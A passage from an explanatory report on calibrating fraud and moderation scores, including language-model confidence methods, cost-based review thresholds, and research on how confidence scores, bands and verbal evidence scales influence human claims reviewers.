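Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how undersampling affects calibration on five public datasets, none of them about fraud. Undersampling raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.186. In the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 ordinary cases for each rare one, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu traced most of that increase to the small training set, since undersampling left only about 50 cases. Meanwhile the F1 score, a measure of detection that developers commonly watch, improved, so developers would not have noticed the problem in a normal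 test.

Another popular technique, SMOTE, creates artificial rare cases by blending real ones. It raised ECE much less, to 0.061, but Elkan's kind of correction doesn't fix this error because the artificial cases change what a typical fraud looks like in the training data. Liu reduced ECE to 0.021 by recalibrating on real cases held back from training, using *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes.

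The insurer's best first step is therefore to recalibrate on recent claims that include fraudulent and honest ones in their real proportions. The formula is more useful afterwards, if the fraud rate changes and there are too few new outcomes to fit another curve.

### Getting a probability from a language model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model that has read a claim file is to ask for one, but small models do this very badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

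Large models do better. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, asked 14 leading models for the probability that a comment was toxic. ECE ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Brier scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.236. The test used only 56 comments, so chance could explain much of the difference between models. More than half were toxic, which makes the test a poor guide to a set of claims where 2% are fraudulent.

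A developer can also use the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and then choosing one. If the prompt asks whether a claim is fraudulent, the developer can read off the probability of "yes". If it asks for the probability of fraud as a number, the developer can average over the digits the model might have written, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does. For example, if the model puts 70% on a first decimal of 8 and 30% on a 2, using the middle of each range gives 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.67.

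These token probabilities depend heavily on the wording that comes before the answer, even though they look more objective than a stated figure. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token probability of the same answers was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated. The main experiment used small open models and general-knowledge questions, but the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

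A third approach is to run the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 40 runs out of 50 call a claim suspicious, the system reports a probability of 80%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers, 50 for each attempt at a question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is from 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but they can still repeat the same mistake across runs. A model that misunderstands what a PDF's creation date means will probably misunderstand it in all 50 runs.

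Ding also compared the methods on 50 science questions with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. ECE was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for the token probability that the answer was true. Combining the rankings gave an ECE of 0.13. The order of the three individual methods is weak evidence about which is better, because there were so few questions and only 39 had usable stated confidence figures. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also cites broad evaluations in which no method was best everywhere and the prompt had a large effect.

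Most of this research uses questions with a definite answer in the text or in the model's general knowledge. Fraud is different, because two claims with identical files can have different outcomes. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested predictions of uncertain outcomes like these on 31 datasets from areas such as finance and medicine. The models had no training examples for the task, and their risk scores came from token probabilities. Median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, both now old models.

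On many datasets the scores were consistently too high or consistently too low, but the ranking of cases was still informative. The models could detect signs of risk without information on how common the outcome was. Recalibration can fix that kind of error quite easily if the insurer has outcome data to calibrate against.

Models seem to estimate probabilities better when they are given known rates for similar cases. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of model-generated experts estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The panels could see the success rates of other agents and on other tasks, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. An insurer could similarly give the model the outcomes of comparable past claims, although estimating a success rate from other success rates is much easier than judging whether one customer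 committed fraud.

Training can also improve calibration, but less reliably for unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that a training method reduced the ECE of a measure based on repeated samples. The ECE fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on unfamiliar kinds, where the error is still too high to rely on the measure.

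Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at developers' public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The insurer has to treat a language model's probability as a raw score, calibrate it on its own claims, and recalibrate whenever it changes the model or the prompt. If the insurer already has a calibrated classifier, that will usually be the better source for the probability.

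### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that catching a fraud saves the insurer 1,500, a review costs 40, and each review of an honest claimant does harm that the insurer values at 100, through delay, worry and intrusive questions. If the probability of fraud is p, a review is worth on average:

1,500p − 40 − 100(1 − p)

This is positive when 1,600p is more than 140, so the insurer should flag claims above 140 / 1,600 = 8.75%. In general:

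threshold = (cost of a review + harm to an honest claimant) / (saving from a caught fraud + harm to an honest claimant)

The claim with a score of 0.80 from balanced training has a real probability of 7.5%, which is too low to justify a review. Reviewing such claims would lose about 19 each on average, but an insurer that treated the 0.80 as a real probability would expect to gain 1,140 from each one. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* makes the same point about payment cards, where decisions based on expected cost save more money than traditional methods but depend on realistic probabilities.

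A threshold of 8.75% means that the insurer should investigate many people who are probably honest. Elkan observes that this can be rational. A bank, for example, may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost far more than annoying a customer. But passing the 8.75% threshold justifies only reviewing an insurance claim, not refusing it.

The threshold also depends on the size of the claim. The insurer should flag a claim when the probability of fraud is above 35% if the fraud would cost 300, but above 1.4% if it would cost 10,000. A single cutoff for every claim wastes handlers' time on small claims and lets large frauds through.

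Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The 1,500 is the difference between catching a fraud and paying it. An insurer that counted it both as a gain from flagged frauds and as a loss from missed ones would set its threshold at 4.5% and flag far too many people.

The least certain number is the harm to honest claimants. In the calibration table, the claims that the model puts at 30% really have a 10% chance of fraud, just above the threshold. Reviewing all 400 gains the insurer 8,000 a month. If the insurer valued the harm at 150, the threshold would rise to 11.5% and reviewing the same claims would lose it 10,000 a month. Somebody in the company has to choose this value, which decides whether 360 honest people a month face an investigation, and the claimants would probably set it higher.

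The calculation also assumes that handlers catch every fraud they review and clear every honest claimant, but real handlers make mistakes. Suppose they catch 80% of the frauds they review and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest claims, and each wrongful refusal does harm valued at 2,000. The average saving from a reviewed fraud drops to 1,200, the average harm to an honest claimant doubles to 200, and the threshold becomes 240 / 1,400, or 17%. If handlers tend to agree with flags, the insurer should flag fewer cases.

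Imperfect probabilities are another reason to treat the formula as a starting point. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of university teaching slides, recommends trying different thresholds on data held back from training and choosing the one with the lowest measured cost. In its example using German credit data, the best threshold for one popular type of model was far from the theoretical one.

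### Using confidence to select posts for review

Online platforms can let software decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to moderators. Two studies from October 2026 tested whether a model's confidence can distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. Both used *System One models*, a new kind of product that returns a choice or a probability instead of text. Yadav paid $0.000025 per comment, so scoring every post is affordable.

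Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two such models, Jev and Laya, on five sets of posts that people had already labelled. They looked at what would happen if a platform acted automatically whenever the model's confidence was at least 0.8. Jev, which also received similar past decisions as examples, gave these results:

| Posts | Accuracy on all posts | Share with confidence of 0.8 or more | Accuracy on that share |
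|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, safe or unsafe | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Twitter, offensive or not | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain, offensive or not | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Reddit, which community rule | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy, which rule | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |

Jev was consistently more accurate when it was more confident. A platform that followed this rule would send about 1,040 of the 3,689 Bluesky posts to moderators, including roughly 340 of the model's 490 mistakes. Moderators would not see the other 150. However, the confidence score isn't a reliable probability. On the Reddit posts, decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8 were right only about two-thirds of the time.

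Laya's confidence was much less useful. On the Bluesky posts it reached 0.8 in 19% of cases, and Laya was slightly less accurate on those than on the rest. A confidence threshold that works for one model may not work for another, even if both return the same kind of number.

Yadav asked whether a model is unsure about the same comments that divide people. The study covered 142,658 public comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The model, which Yadav doesn't name, was badly overconfident. On an ordinary sample of comments, when it gave a 97% probability of toxicity, on average only 49% of raters agreed. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error on that sample from 0.33 to 0.13.

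The model's confidence was almost unrelated to human disagreement. The correlation between its uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was −0.04, so if anything it was slightly more confident about the comments that divided people. It gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of toxicity when only 40% of raters had called it toxic. Yadav warns that a platform relying on confidence could hide satire, coded language and other contested posts from the moderators who most need to see them. On a smaller set of 435 comments, however, the model's uncertainty was slightly better than chance at finding the contested ones. The results are a good reason not to use this model's confidence to find contested posts, but they don't show that the model is reliably more confident about those posts.

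Asking more specific questions worked better. Yadav had the model judge separately whether each comment was an insult, a threat, obscene and so on, and then measured how borderline those answers were. This measure identified the most contested comments with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for plain confidence (0.50 is chance). The AUROC fell to 0.52 on hate-speech posts from another platform, and the method didn't help specialised toxicity models, whose own confidence already followed human disagreement fairly well.

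Confidence did better at saving money. Yadav again assumed that a human review settles the matter, and set the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, removing an acceptable one at 1, and a review at 0.5. If a comment has a probability p of being toxic, leaving it up costs 5p on average and removing it costs 1 − p. A review is cheapest only when both are above 0.5, so moderators should see comments with a toxicity probability between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, automatic removal is cheaper.

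Sending moderators the comments with raw scores nearest 0.5 came close to this rule, but only by luck. The raw scores were so inflated that 0.5 corresponded to a real figure of about 24%, well inside the range worth reviewing. When Yadav corrected the scores first and then chose the comments nearest 50%, the result was slightly worse than picking at random. A platform with calibrated probabilities should choose posts by expected cost and use a separate method to find posts that people disagree about.

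A report should also state which of the two kinds of uncertainty its probability expresses. An insurance claim is either fraudulent or honest, even if nobody ever finds out which, but whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may depend on who is judging it. Without that explanation, a moderator who reads "50% likely to be toxic" can't tell whether the model lacks information or half of all readers would object.

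## Showing a confidence score to the reviewer

Once the insurer has calibrated its model, the report on the water-damage claim could include a confidence score, such as 40%. Whether to include it depends on how it affects the handler's decision, and experiments have had mixed results. In some, people shifted their judgments toward scores or verdicts that researchers had assigned at random. In another, people shifted away from confident accusations, even when the system making them was right 89% of the time.

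### Scores that pull people along

Police use facial recognition software to compare an image of an unknown offender with a database and list possible matches, often with a score for each. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 online participants a face from surveillance footage and three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

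Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the offender. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the similarity at 4.2 on average for a score of 98, 3.6 for 90 and 3.2 for 84. But the scores didn't affect whom they picked. Of the 110 people who identified somebody, about a third chose each candidate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a score changes how a face looks to people, but not that it changes whom they accuse.

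The study could have missed such an effect because most participants did badly on an attention check and all three scores were high. It also had no comparison group that saw no scores, so nobody knows whether seeing three high scores made people more willing to pick someone.

A second task replaced the scores with background information, which did change people's choices. Of the 84 who identified somebody, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison at the time and 23% the man who had served in the military. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may bias people more than a number, although the race of the faces also differed between the two tasks. If they are right, a line in the report about a customer's earlier disputed claims could bias a reviewer more than the confidence score.

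The order of results can sway professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of computer searches before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match. So if an insurer removes the score but sorts the handler's queue by suspicion, the score may still have some influence on the handler.

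An earlier experiment shows more clearly how such information affects judgment. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Most of them saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers attributed the labels to a computer or to another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels gave no evidence of the right answer.

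When the photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same person 25% of the time under a "same" label and 17% under a "different" label. When the photographs showed the same person, the "same" label raised correct answers from 66% to 72%. Howard and colleagues analysed this with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. The labels had no clear effect on how well volunteers could tell matching photographs from non-matching ones, but they changed how much evidence volunteers wanted before answering "same". Labels from a computer and from a human influenced volunteers equally, much as in the Lancaster experiment by Pearson and colleagues.

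If a label made the insurer's handlers more suspicious by the same amount on all 670 flags, they would uphold about 11 more of the 180 true suspicions and 39 more of the 490 false ones. A label that carries no information can be expected to produce this poor result. A good score does better because it is usually higher for fraudulent claims, so handlers become more suspicious mostly of those claims.

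### Confidence that rubs off

A displayed score can also change how confident reviewers are in their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to guess from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 guesses alone, 40 alongside an AI system and 40 alone again, stating their confidence each time. The AI was right in 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was also 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

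While participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own guesses moved toward 80%. Part of this change remained after they stopped using the AI, but their accuracy stayed the same. Three-quarters of them were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence level made their calibration worse. More confident participants were slightly more accurate in the first round, but this difference was no longer detectable in later rounds.

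Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so some of the change may reflect practice. Immediate feedback on each answer weakened the effect, which suggests it could be stronger for fraud handlers, who may wait months to learn whether they were right and never find out when a claim is closed for lack of evidence.

An insurer might ask for a second opinion whenever a handler is unsure about a claim. If seeing a high confidence score makes handlers surer of themselves, fewer claims will get one even though the handlers' judgment is no better. The insurer also can't treat a handler's certainty as independent support for the score.

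In the groups that used the AI as an adviser, participants who first disagreed with it switched to its answer at least 60% of the time. This was mostly sensible, because the AI was considerably more accurate than they were. Deferring to an AI is harmful only when people do it more than the quality of its advice justifies.

### Resistance to accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to insurance work. It found that people wrongly rejected AI judgments that confidently called an account a lie. The 373 participants judged short accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines, and half the accounts were lies. More than half of the accounts in the collection involved a possible insurance motive, such as exaggerating the side effects of surgery to get more compensation.

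Participants saw each account next to a verdict from a made-up lie detector, shown on a slider from −50 (surely a lie) to +50 (surely true). They gave their own answers on an identical slider. The researchers told some participants that the detector was 54% accurate and the others that it was 89% accurate, and the verdicts each group saw were correct about that often.

People's answers moved further from the 89% detector's verdicts as its confidence rose, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On average, people's answers were 19 points closer to the truthful end than the detector's when its verdict was "lie", and 5 points closer to the lying end when its verdict was "truth".

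Loconte and colleagues measured performance with the *AUC* (also called the AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true account is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. The better detector scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored only 0.76. The weaker detector scored 0.54 alone, and people using it scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

The loss of accuracy is real, but the growing gap is weaker evidence that people reject confident accusations, because an extreme score leaves more room to deviate. Someone who ignored the detector and left every slider at 0 would be 5 points away from a verdict of −5 and 45 points away from one of −45.

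Room to deviate can't explain why the gap was larger for "lie" than for "truth", since the slider is symmetrical. A general tendency to believe people can. The verdicts were about 25 points from the middle on average, which puts people's average answers at roughly −6 after a "lie" and +20 after a "truth". Someone who went halfway to the detector's verdict and then added 7 points for honesty would produce about the same averages:

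| Detector's verdict | Person's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| −45, confident "lie" | −15.5 | 29.5 toward truth |
| −5, hesitant "lie" | +4.5 | 9.5 toward truth |
| +5, hesitant "truth" | +9.5 | 4.5 toward truth |
| +45, confident "truth" | +29.5 | 15.5 toward lie |

This person deviates most from the confident accusation but still agrees that the account is a lie. They overrule only the hesitant accusation. Reluctance to accuse anyone could therefore have produced the main pattern without any special dislike of confident machines.

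Loconte and colleagues also measured the size of the gap regardless of direction. It grew with confidence for "lie" verdicts but not clearly for "truth" verdicts. In the table, the gap grows for both, though much less for "truth" verdicts. Differences between individuals could hide that smaller increase. The simple explanation is plausible, but these results don't prove it.

The researchers offer a similar explanation for the reluctance. Under *truth-default theory*, people assume that others are honest unless they have a strong reason to doubt it, and wrongly accusing someone has bad social consequences. Overconfidence probably contributed too. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to deviate more, although people are generally close to chance at this.

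The researchers assigned each detector's confidence at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. People were right to discount confident verdicts from the 54% detector, but they would have done better to follow every verdict from the other detector.

A calibrated score already reflects the share of flagged claimants who are honest. At the insurer that share is nearly three-quarters, which gives claims handlers more reason than these participants to lean toward honesty. But a handler who sees 86% and lowers it because most customers are honest has counted the base rate twice and will let frauds through.

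The participants also had little at stake. They received £1.80 whether or not they were right, and nobody suffered if they called an account a lie. Loconte and colleagues think real consequences might make people even more reluctant to accuse. But a handler whose manager counts the money saved by refusing claims might well be more willing to accuse.

### Too much weight for bad scores, too little for good ones

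People can both defer to scores and resist them if they give most scores some weight but adjust that weight too little for how good the score is. As a rough estimate from the lie-detection experiment, a person who copied the detector would have given answers that differed by about 50 points on average between "lie" and "truth" verdicts. The actual difference was about 20 points with the 54% detector and 30 points with the 89% one.

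People gave a detector barely better than chance about two-fifths of full weight, and a very good one only three-fifths. Telling them the accuracy helped, but not nearly enough. The random face scores changed people's ratings even though they deserved no weight. The same habit of adjusting too little for accuracy makes reviewers rely too much on a poor model and too little on a good one.

Reviewers may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that AI assistance can make decisions worse if a person treats their own information and the AI's as independent when the two overlap. In the flagged claim, a late file date with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the probability of fraud to 60%. If the report shows 60% and the handler then notices the date and adjusts for it again, the odds go from 144:98 to 576:98, and the handler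 believes there is an 85% chance of fraud without having learned anything new.

A report that shows a score should therefore list the main evidence the score already takes into account. For example, "60%, including the late date on the invoice" gives the handler a chance to avoid counting the date twice. It also shows what would count as new evidence, such as the plumber's answer on the phone.

### Replacing the score with bands

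*Coarsening* replaces a continuous score with a few bands, such as "above 50%" and "below 50%". Many systems already do this with colours or risk levels. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) worked out where to put the boundary between bands and tested it on professional loan assessors.

Removing information can help someone who gives the model too little weight. A loan officer with doubts about an applicant might approve the loan if the model put the chance of repayment at 90% but refuse at 55%, even though 55% is high enough to make the loan worthwhile. If the display shows only "above 50%", the officer can't tell the two cases apart. Because the message could mean anything from 50% to 100%, it may persuade the officer to approve both. This doesn't mislead the officer, since the message is true in both cases.

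The best boundary depends on costs, like the insurer's threshold for flagging claims. A lender who knew only the score should approve a loan if the probability of repayment is above:

cut-point = loss from an unpaid loan / (loss from an unpaid loan + gain from a repaid loan)

Dreyfuss and Hoong call this the *AI-only boundary*. Moving the cut-point away from it changes the advice on cases near the boundary. It also changes how strong each message is, and so how many people follow it. The AI-only boundary is close to the best choice when small moves of the cut-point have little effect on who follows the message, and when the cases in which people follow it are no better or worse, on average, than the rest. If reviewers weighed all the evidence perfectly, showing them the exact score would be best.

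The experiment used 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years of experience. Each decided 50 real past applications, ten with each of five displays, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Correct approvals and refusals paid the same, so the cut-point under the formula was 50%.

| What the specialist saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.8% |
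| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cut-point beat the exact score by 4 percentage points, and decisions were about 7% faster. Neither the exact score nor the other two cut-points did clearly better than no AI. An insurer that divides its scores into green, amber and red at convenient round numbers could easily lose the whole benefit.

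Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to the right display. When the specialists could choose, 69 picked the exact score, 45 a band and 35 no AI. About half of those who had done best with a band still chose the exact score.

The result probably overstates how useful bands would be in fraud work. The model had all the information the specialists had, and following its score with a 50% cutoff would have been right 82% of the time, so "Above 50%" was in effect a good instruction to approve. Some of the gain may have come from telling people what to do, not from hiding the details of the score. In fraud work, a claims handler who has just spoken to the plumber knows something the model doesn't, and should sometimes overrule it.

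However, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which bands did no better than exact scores, as Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge. Participants in that experiment also gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. The experiment used non-specialists and a different kind of band, which gave the average score within each range.

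In the 2025 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about, and that people should decide the uncertain ones with the full score shown to them. Even under this arrangement, showing people the score added almost nothing. Their method assumes that the AI's prediction affects people's accuracy only through the probability it implies. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI have overlapping information, as a handler and a fraud model do when they read the same file.

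### A cut-point for the insurer

Suppose a handler has to decide whether to pass a flagged claim to an investigator. The investigation costs 300, does harm valued at 300 if the claimant is honest, and saves 1,500 if it catches a fraud. The formula for flagging claims gives a cut-point here of (300 + 300) / (1,500 + 300), or 33%.

After calibration, the insurer's 670 flagged claims fall into groups with fraud rates of 10%, 40% and 86%. The three possible displays would tell the handler this:

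| Claims | Exact score | Band | No score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | Below the cut-point: 10% are fraudulent | 27% of flags are fraudulent |
| 200 | 40% | Above the cut-point: 52% are fraudulent | 27% of flags are fraudulent |
| 70 | 86% | Above the cut-point: 52% are fraudulent | 27% of flags are fraudulent |

A handler who is reluctant to accuse might see 40% and clear the claim, although an investigation would be worth 120 on average. The band makes the handler more likely to send the claim for investigation. If the insurer put the line at 50% because it looked natural, these 200 claims would fall below it, and if handlers cleared them all, the insurer would lose 24,000 a month.

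Passing the cut-point, like passing the threshold for flagging, does not justify refusing a claim, because 130 of the 270 claims above the cut-point are honest. The report should name the action to take, for example "Worth investigating: about half of claims at this level prove fraudulent", rather than use a general term such as "high risk", whose meaning the handler would have to guess.

### How confidence affects the search for evidence

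A score can also affect how carefully the reviewer checks a claim. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people made less effort when the AI was confident. This can be efficient, since a well-calibrated model's confident predictions are usually right. But 10 of the 70 claims in the insurer's top group are honest, and those customers may be refused unless the reviewer reads their files carefully.

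Fraud analysts may not stop looking so easily. In *Drilling into dashboards*, Morar, Baber and colleagues (2019) studied card transactions that were suspicious enough to trigger an alert but not enough for the computer to act alone. The computer suggested which type of fraud each case involved, and participants decided whether the suggestion was right. Sometimes the dashboard already showed all the relevant information, and otherwise they had to open more windows to see it.

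Participants adapted their decisions to the computer's confidence. They also opened more windows than they needed to, but spent their time efficiently on relevant information. People can evidently keep checking when they see a confidence score. But opening extra windows doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors, so the study is only mildly reassuring about honest customers with high scores.

### Exact score, band or no score

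The exact score is most useful to a reviewer making several decisions about the same case. A 40% chance of fraud may justify an investigation but not a delay in paying for emergency repairs, and one band can't guide both decisions. The reviewer also needs the exact score to combine it properly with new evidence. Reviewers can realistically do this only if the score is calibrated on flagged claims and they know what went into it and have learned how to update it. An insurer that can't meet these conditions is better off keeping the exact score in its software and using it to set thresholds, so that it doesn't influence how anyone reads the file.

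A band suits a decision that handlers make many times a month with similar costs each time, especially if they tend to ignore a good model and rarely have information the model lacks. Deciding whether to send a claim to an investigator is a reasonable candidate. The insurer has to calculate the cut-point from its own costs and recalculate it when those costs change.

Leaving the score out makes most sense when the insurer wants a second, independent judgment. If a handler has to decide whether two photographs show the same damaged ceiling, seeing a score of 98 may change how similar they look. Leaving the score out also makes sense when nobody has calibrated it. But the handler still knows from the flag that something looked suspicious, so the machine still has some influence, and without the score the handler can't tell a 10% case from an 86% one.

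A button that reveals the score on request may attract the reviewers most likely to defer to it. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which some people could choose whether to see a lie detector's predictions. Those who asked for them were more likely to follow an accusation than people who had no choice. Stewart and Kukucka propose a safer design that hides the score until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

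For the water-damage claim, the insurer could show the band while the handler is deciding whether to investigate, and leave the score out of the report when the handler is deciding whether to refuse the claim. By then the file should contain the plumber's job record and the customer's proof of payment, which are much better evidence about this customer than a score the model calculated before anyone had asked for them.

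## Putting the strength of suspicion into words

A report that leaves out the confidence score still has to convey to the handler how strong the suspicion is, and the obvious alternative is to use words. People interpret phrases such as "weak support" or "may be fraudulent" very differently, although these phrases seem safer than a number because they sound less definite. In some experiments, a phrase meant to express mild suspicion made readers think the suspect was more likely to be innocent.

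### Verbal scales

Forensic scientists try to fix the meaning of such phrases with *verbal scales*, which give each range of likelihood ratios a label. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) sets out labels based on the ENFSI guideline. *Communicating LR-conclusions in forensic reports* (Sjerps and Ypma, 2024) describes the Netherlands Forensic Institute's own wording for cases with too little data to calculate a ratio.

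| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI-based label | Dutch wording: if the suspicion is true, the findings are |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Appreciably more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | Far more probable |
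| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | Extremely probable |

The labels in the middle column describe support for an explanation, while the Dutch phrases describe how probable the findings are. Morrison and colleagues argue that only wording like the Dutch expresses a likelihood ratio, but none of the experiments they reviewed had tested such wording.

The boundaries between labels are arbitrary. "Strong support" starts at 1,000 in this table but at 10,000 on the scale cited in *Current state*, an article on DNA evidence. A ratio of 30 to 100 is only "moderate support" in the table but "very strong evidence" under a statistical convention cited in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026). Sjerps and Ypma compare the problem to describing distance, since a mile is far for a snail but close for an athlete.

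A label also covers a wide range of probabilities. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, the ratios that count as moderate support, including the flag's 18, correspond to a 17% to 67% chance of fraud. The insurer's cut-point for sending a claim to an investigator was 33%, so a handler who knows only that the support is moderate can't tell whether an investigation is worth the cost.

Experts may also choose labels that are too strong. Aggadi and colleagues reanalysed tests in which professional face examiners compared pairs of photographs, and estimated a likelihood ratio for each pair from the spread of their answers. One pair had a ratio of about 50, yet 32 of the 60 examiners chose "extremely strong support" for the photographs showing the same person. Those 32 were right, but much surer than the test results justified. Some of the tests used deliberately difficult photographs, so the ratios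 could be higher in easier casework.

According to *Current state*, the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance gives the ratio priority over the verbal term and forbids converting a word back into a number. But a handler who sees only "moderate support" has to do something similar to decide how much weight to give it.

### The weak evidence effect

Labels at the bottom of the scale can push readers in the wrong direction. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave 494 students and online workers a summary of a theft trial in which an expert's evidence pointed to the accused. Some saw the strength of the evidence as a number and others as a label.

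Perkins's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes results Martire presented at a conference. Participants who read that the evidence was 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe had made the mark became slightly more convinced of guilt, as they should. Those who read the corresponding label, "weak or limited" support, became less convinced, a reversal known as the *weak evidence effect*.

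Martire and colleagues found the effect again in a second experiment with 411 people, but only when the evidence pointed to guilt. They think expectations may explain it. Jurors presumably expect a prosecution expert to bring good evidence, so if the expert offers only weak support, they may conclude that nothing better exists. A claims handler could reason the same way about a fraud system that has searched the whole file and found only a late date.

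Martire's team then compared four ways of presenting the evidence, using a summary of a burglary trial and 404 participants. Morrison and colleagues report how many people showed the weak evidence effect with each:

| Presentation of weak evidence | Participants showing the effect |
|---|---|
| Label alone | 64% |
| A cross on an unnumbered line from one explanation to the other | 38% |
| Label with the whole verbal scale and its number ranges | 32% |
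| Number alone | 13% |

Showing the whole scale halved the problem, probably because readers could see that "weak" was still on the side of guilt. Showing only the number reduced it further. Some of the remaining 13% may not have been paying attention, which Morrison and colleagues mention as a possible cause of similar answers in other online studies.

This matters for insurance because most of the evidence in a claim file is likely to fall near the bottom of a forensic scale. Aggadi and colleagues suspect that the very high ratios possible with DNA influenced the design of these scales. In an earlier example, the late date on the plumber's invoice had a ratio of 4, which counts as weak support on the scale. Yet it raised the chance of fraud on a flagged claim from 27% to 60%. A handler who took "weak support" as reassurance would lower their estimate from 27% when they should raise it,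 and might close the claim.

Several weak findings can also amount to strong evidence together. Suppose the file contains three independent findings, each with a ratio of 4. Their combined ratio is 64, which raises the chance of fraud on a flagged claim from 27% to 96%. Sjerps and Ypma warn of a "salami strategy", in which readers discard uncertain pieces of evidence one at a time until none are left. Labeling each finding "weak" makes this mistake more likely, so the report should state the combined strength if the insurer has the figures.

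### How well people understand likelihood ratios

Giving the ratio as a number avoids most of these reversals, but people still don't revise their odds by the amount it implies. Researchers measure the revision with the *effective likelihood ratio*, which is a person's odds after seeing the evidence divided by their odds before. Suppose a handler thinks a claim has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, learns that the flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, and raises the estimate to 10%. The odds have risen from 2:98 to 10:90, so the effective ratio is about 5.4 rather than 18.

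Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that effective ratios were nearly always much too low. People often treated a ratio of 1 million as if it were less than 10. This happened whether the strength of the evidence was given as a number, a label or a *random-match probability*, which is the chance that an unrelated person or object would match. No format was consistently closest to the correct answer.

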